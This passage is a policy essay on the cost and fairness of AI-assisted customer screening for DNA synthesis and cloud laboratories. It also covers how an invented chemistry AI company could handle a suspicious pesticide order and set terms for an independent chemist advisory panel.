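Half an hour is a reasonable guess for how long a simple check takes. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) expected two experienced people to take no more than 30 minutes to check each customer in a set with simulated orders for sensitive DNA. The checks cost an average of $14.04 per customer, which implies about 16 minutes at the wage they assumed. When an AI model gathered the information and a person made the decision, the cost fell to $1.18. The best model raised or withheld warnings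 correctly 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the people, although the test used only 41 customer profiles. At these rates, checking 1,010 users would cost about $14,200 by hand or $1,200 with AI.

Those figures leave out correspondence with the customer, which can take much longer. Acelas reported in a grant application (*AI to screen DNA orders*) that trained staff at these companies spend up to several hours on one flagged order. At four hours each, the invented company would need 4,040 hours, or more than two full-time reviewers out of a staff of 20. DNA suppliers have complained about this workload for years. When the US government revised its screening guidance, many respondents said that reviewing false alarms by hand was the greatest cost of screening because it needs expert staff (*Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*).

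Reviewers also make mistakes. If they judge 90% of the flagged users correctly, they will refuse about 9 malicious users and 100 honest ones. More than nine in ten of the people they refuse will have done nothing wrong, so the company needs a quick way for users to appeal.

The false alarms may also be spread unevenly among users. Suppose a tenth of the users have no university or company email address, and the check wrongly flags 5% of them but still only 1% of the others. It now flags about 1,410 people, and the review takes 705 hours. The company does 40% more work without catching any more malicious users, and the honest users without such an address receive more than a third of the false alarms.

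This could easily happen. DNA suppliers have found that legitimate customers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, including staff of well-established universities, commonly use personal email addresses (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026, *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*). Researchers in China also use personal addresses more often (*AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders*, 2026). The company could accept other evidence from these users, such as publications or grants, but somebody would have to read it.

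Checking fewer people thoroughly would take less work. Carter and colleagues describe an emerging agreement among DNA suppliers to make basic checks on everyone and closer checks on customers who order sensitive sequences. The invented company could save its closer check for users who ask the laboratory to make something. If 2,000 users do so in a year, the check will wrongly flag about 20 of them, and reviewing those cases will take ten hours. An attacker who had a private laboratory and wanted only a route from the planner would face only the basic check, so the planner would still need its own limits on dangerous molecules.

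Office staff can confirm who a customer is and where they work, and a chemist can judge whether the molecules fit the customer's stated purpose, though mainly in her own area. Carter and colleagues describe a workshop participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering who struggled to assess sequences from several organisms, and they note that an expert on one pathogen may know little about others. A drug chemist may be similarly unsure about pesticides.

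The company should decide on individual users, within any minimum rules the government sets. It should consult the panel on the criteria and let the panel inspect a sample of decisions. If the panel took part in every decision on the original 1,010 users, with one member reviewing each file, the five chemists would each have about 100 hours of work. They would also see what rival researchers were trying to make, and a veto over individual users would let them shut out a competitor.

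### A suspicious request

A customer registered as a pesticide start-up asks the laboratory for a series of molecules related to a known insecticide. The toxicity predictor rates one of them as extremely dangerous to people, and the customer then orders a larger batch of it.

A chemist can probably tell within an hour or two how odd this is. Pesticide researchers often make a series of similar molecules, and some turn out too toxic to use, but the researchers rarely have a reason to order more of those. But she does not know whether the start-up exists, whether sending the product abroad would require an export licence, or whether the police are already watching the customer. Brockmann and colleagues write that cloud laboratories have few warning signs when the work involves new molecules rather than listed ones, and may be unable to verify a customer's stated affiliation.

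The laboratory should pause the job automatically and restart it only if a chemist and the laboratory's safety officer both agree, which gives each of them a veto. A veto is easiest to justify here because it affects a single job and delays an honest customer by only a day or two. If the laboratory only consulted the chemist, a sales manager could overrule her to keep a customer happy. If she alone held the veto, she might approve a chemically sensible order from a start-up that the safety officer knew was fake.

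Neither of them should decide whether the customer has committed a crime. If they still have serious doubts, they should pass the records to the national authority responsible for the Chemical Weapons Convention or to the police. These records could be unusually good evidence because, as Brockmann and colleagues explain, an automated laboratory logs every action and all the data it produces, although investigators may still find it hard to prove what the customer intended. The panel should review the case afterwards, since it could not meet quickly enough to handle the request.

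### Terms for the panel

The five chemists can influence the training data only if they see the plans before training begins. Medical research in the United States has a similar rule, under which an ethics committee must approve most federally funded studies on people before they start and can demand changes to the design. Early review takes time, which matters to a company racing a competitor, so the contract could give the panel ten working days to comment on any step the company can later reverse, and let the company proceed if the panel doesn't respond.

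The panel also needs the confidential results, including failed tests and records of suspicious requests, because a company could easily give it a flattering summary instead. Large clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee, which sees interim results that the doctors running the trial do not, and can recommend stopping it. Panel members would have to keep the confidential results secret, so other chemists could not fully check their reasoning. The panel should at least publish its conclusions and say what kind of evidence it has left out.

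If the company chose and paid the panel, members who wanted another term would have a reason to please it. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, founded in 1980 to study the effects of vehicle pollution, offers a better model. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry funded it, but neither chose its scientists. The invented company could pay a fixed annual fee to the chemical society, which would select the members and pay them the same amount whatever they concluded. Five chemists working 12 days a year at $1,000 a day would cost $60,000. This is a lot for a company of 20 people, so several small companies might share a panel if its members kept each company's secrets from the others.

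Members must also disclose their interests, since one might advise a rival software company and another might work for the drug maker that wants the download. The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on risks in food, publishes its experts' declarations of interests. The panel could do the same and bar members from voting on decisions in which they have a direct stake. Some industrial chemists will be unable to join because they are not allowed to name their clients, and finding replacements could delay the work.

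Disclosure doesn't help a member who is afraid to disagree. EFSA's rules require its panels to record minority opinions. In 2009, the British government dismissed David Nutt as chair of its advisory council on drugs after he said publicly that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than several illegal drugs. Other members resigned in protest, and the following year the government published principles that let advisers speak publicly even when their advice conflicted with its policy. In the invented case, the contract should prevent the company from having a member removed for an opinion, and should let her publish a dissent. A dissent could reveal an unrepaired weakness, so the company might need a short, fixed period to repair it before publication.

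Finally, the company should have to answer the panel's advice in public, within perhaps 30 days, and give reasons for anything it rejects. The head of the OPCW has long published replies to its scientific advisers, including the *Response to the Report of the Eighteenth Session* (2012). In the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025), he agreed that the advisers should hold technical workshops, picked out three topics as particularly useful, and asked them to study the misuse of pesticides and of the drones that spray them. The advice sometimes leads to action, as when the OPCW set up its working group on AI after the advisers recommended it (OPCW (2025)).

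The 2025 reply did not openly reject any of the advice, so it shows little about what happens when the two sides disagree. British law requires the government to respond in Parliament to the annual progress reports of the Climate Change Committee, its independent adviser on emissions, even when the committee finds that the government is failing. A similar duty would not force the invented company to follow the panel's advice, but customers and investors could see that the company had overruled its chemists and judge its reasons. For urgent or sensitive matters, such as the suspicious pesticide order, the company could answer the panel privately at first and publish its reply once disclosure would no longer help an attacker or spoil an investigation.
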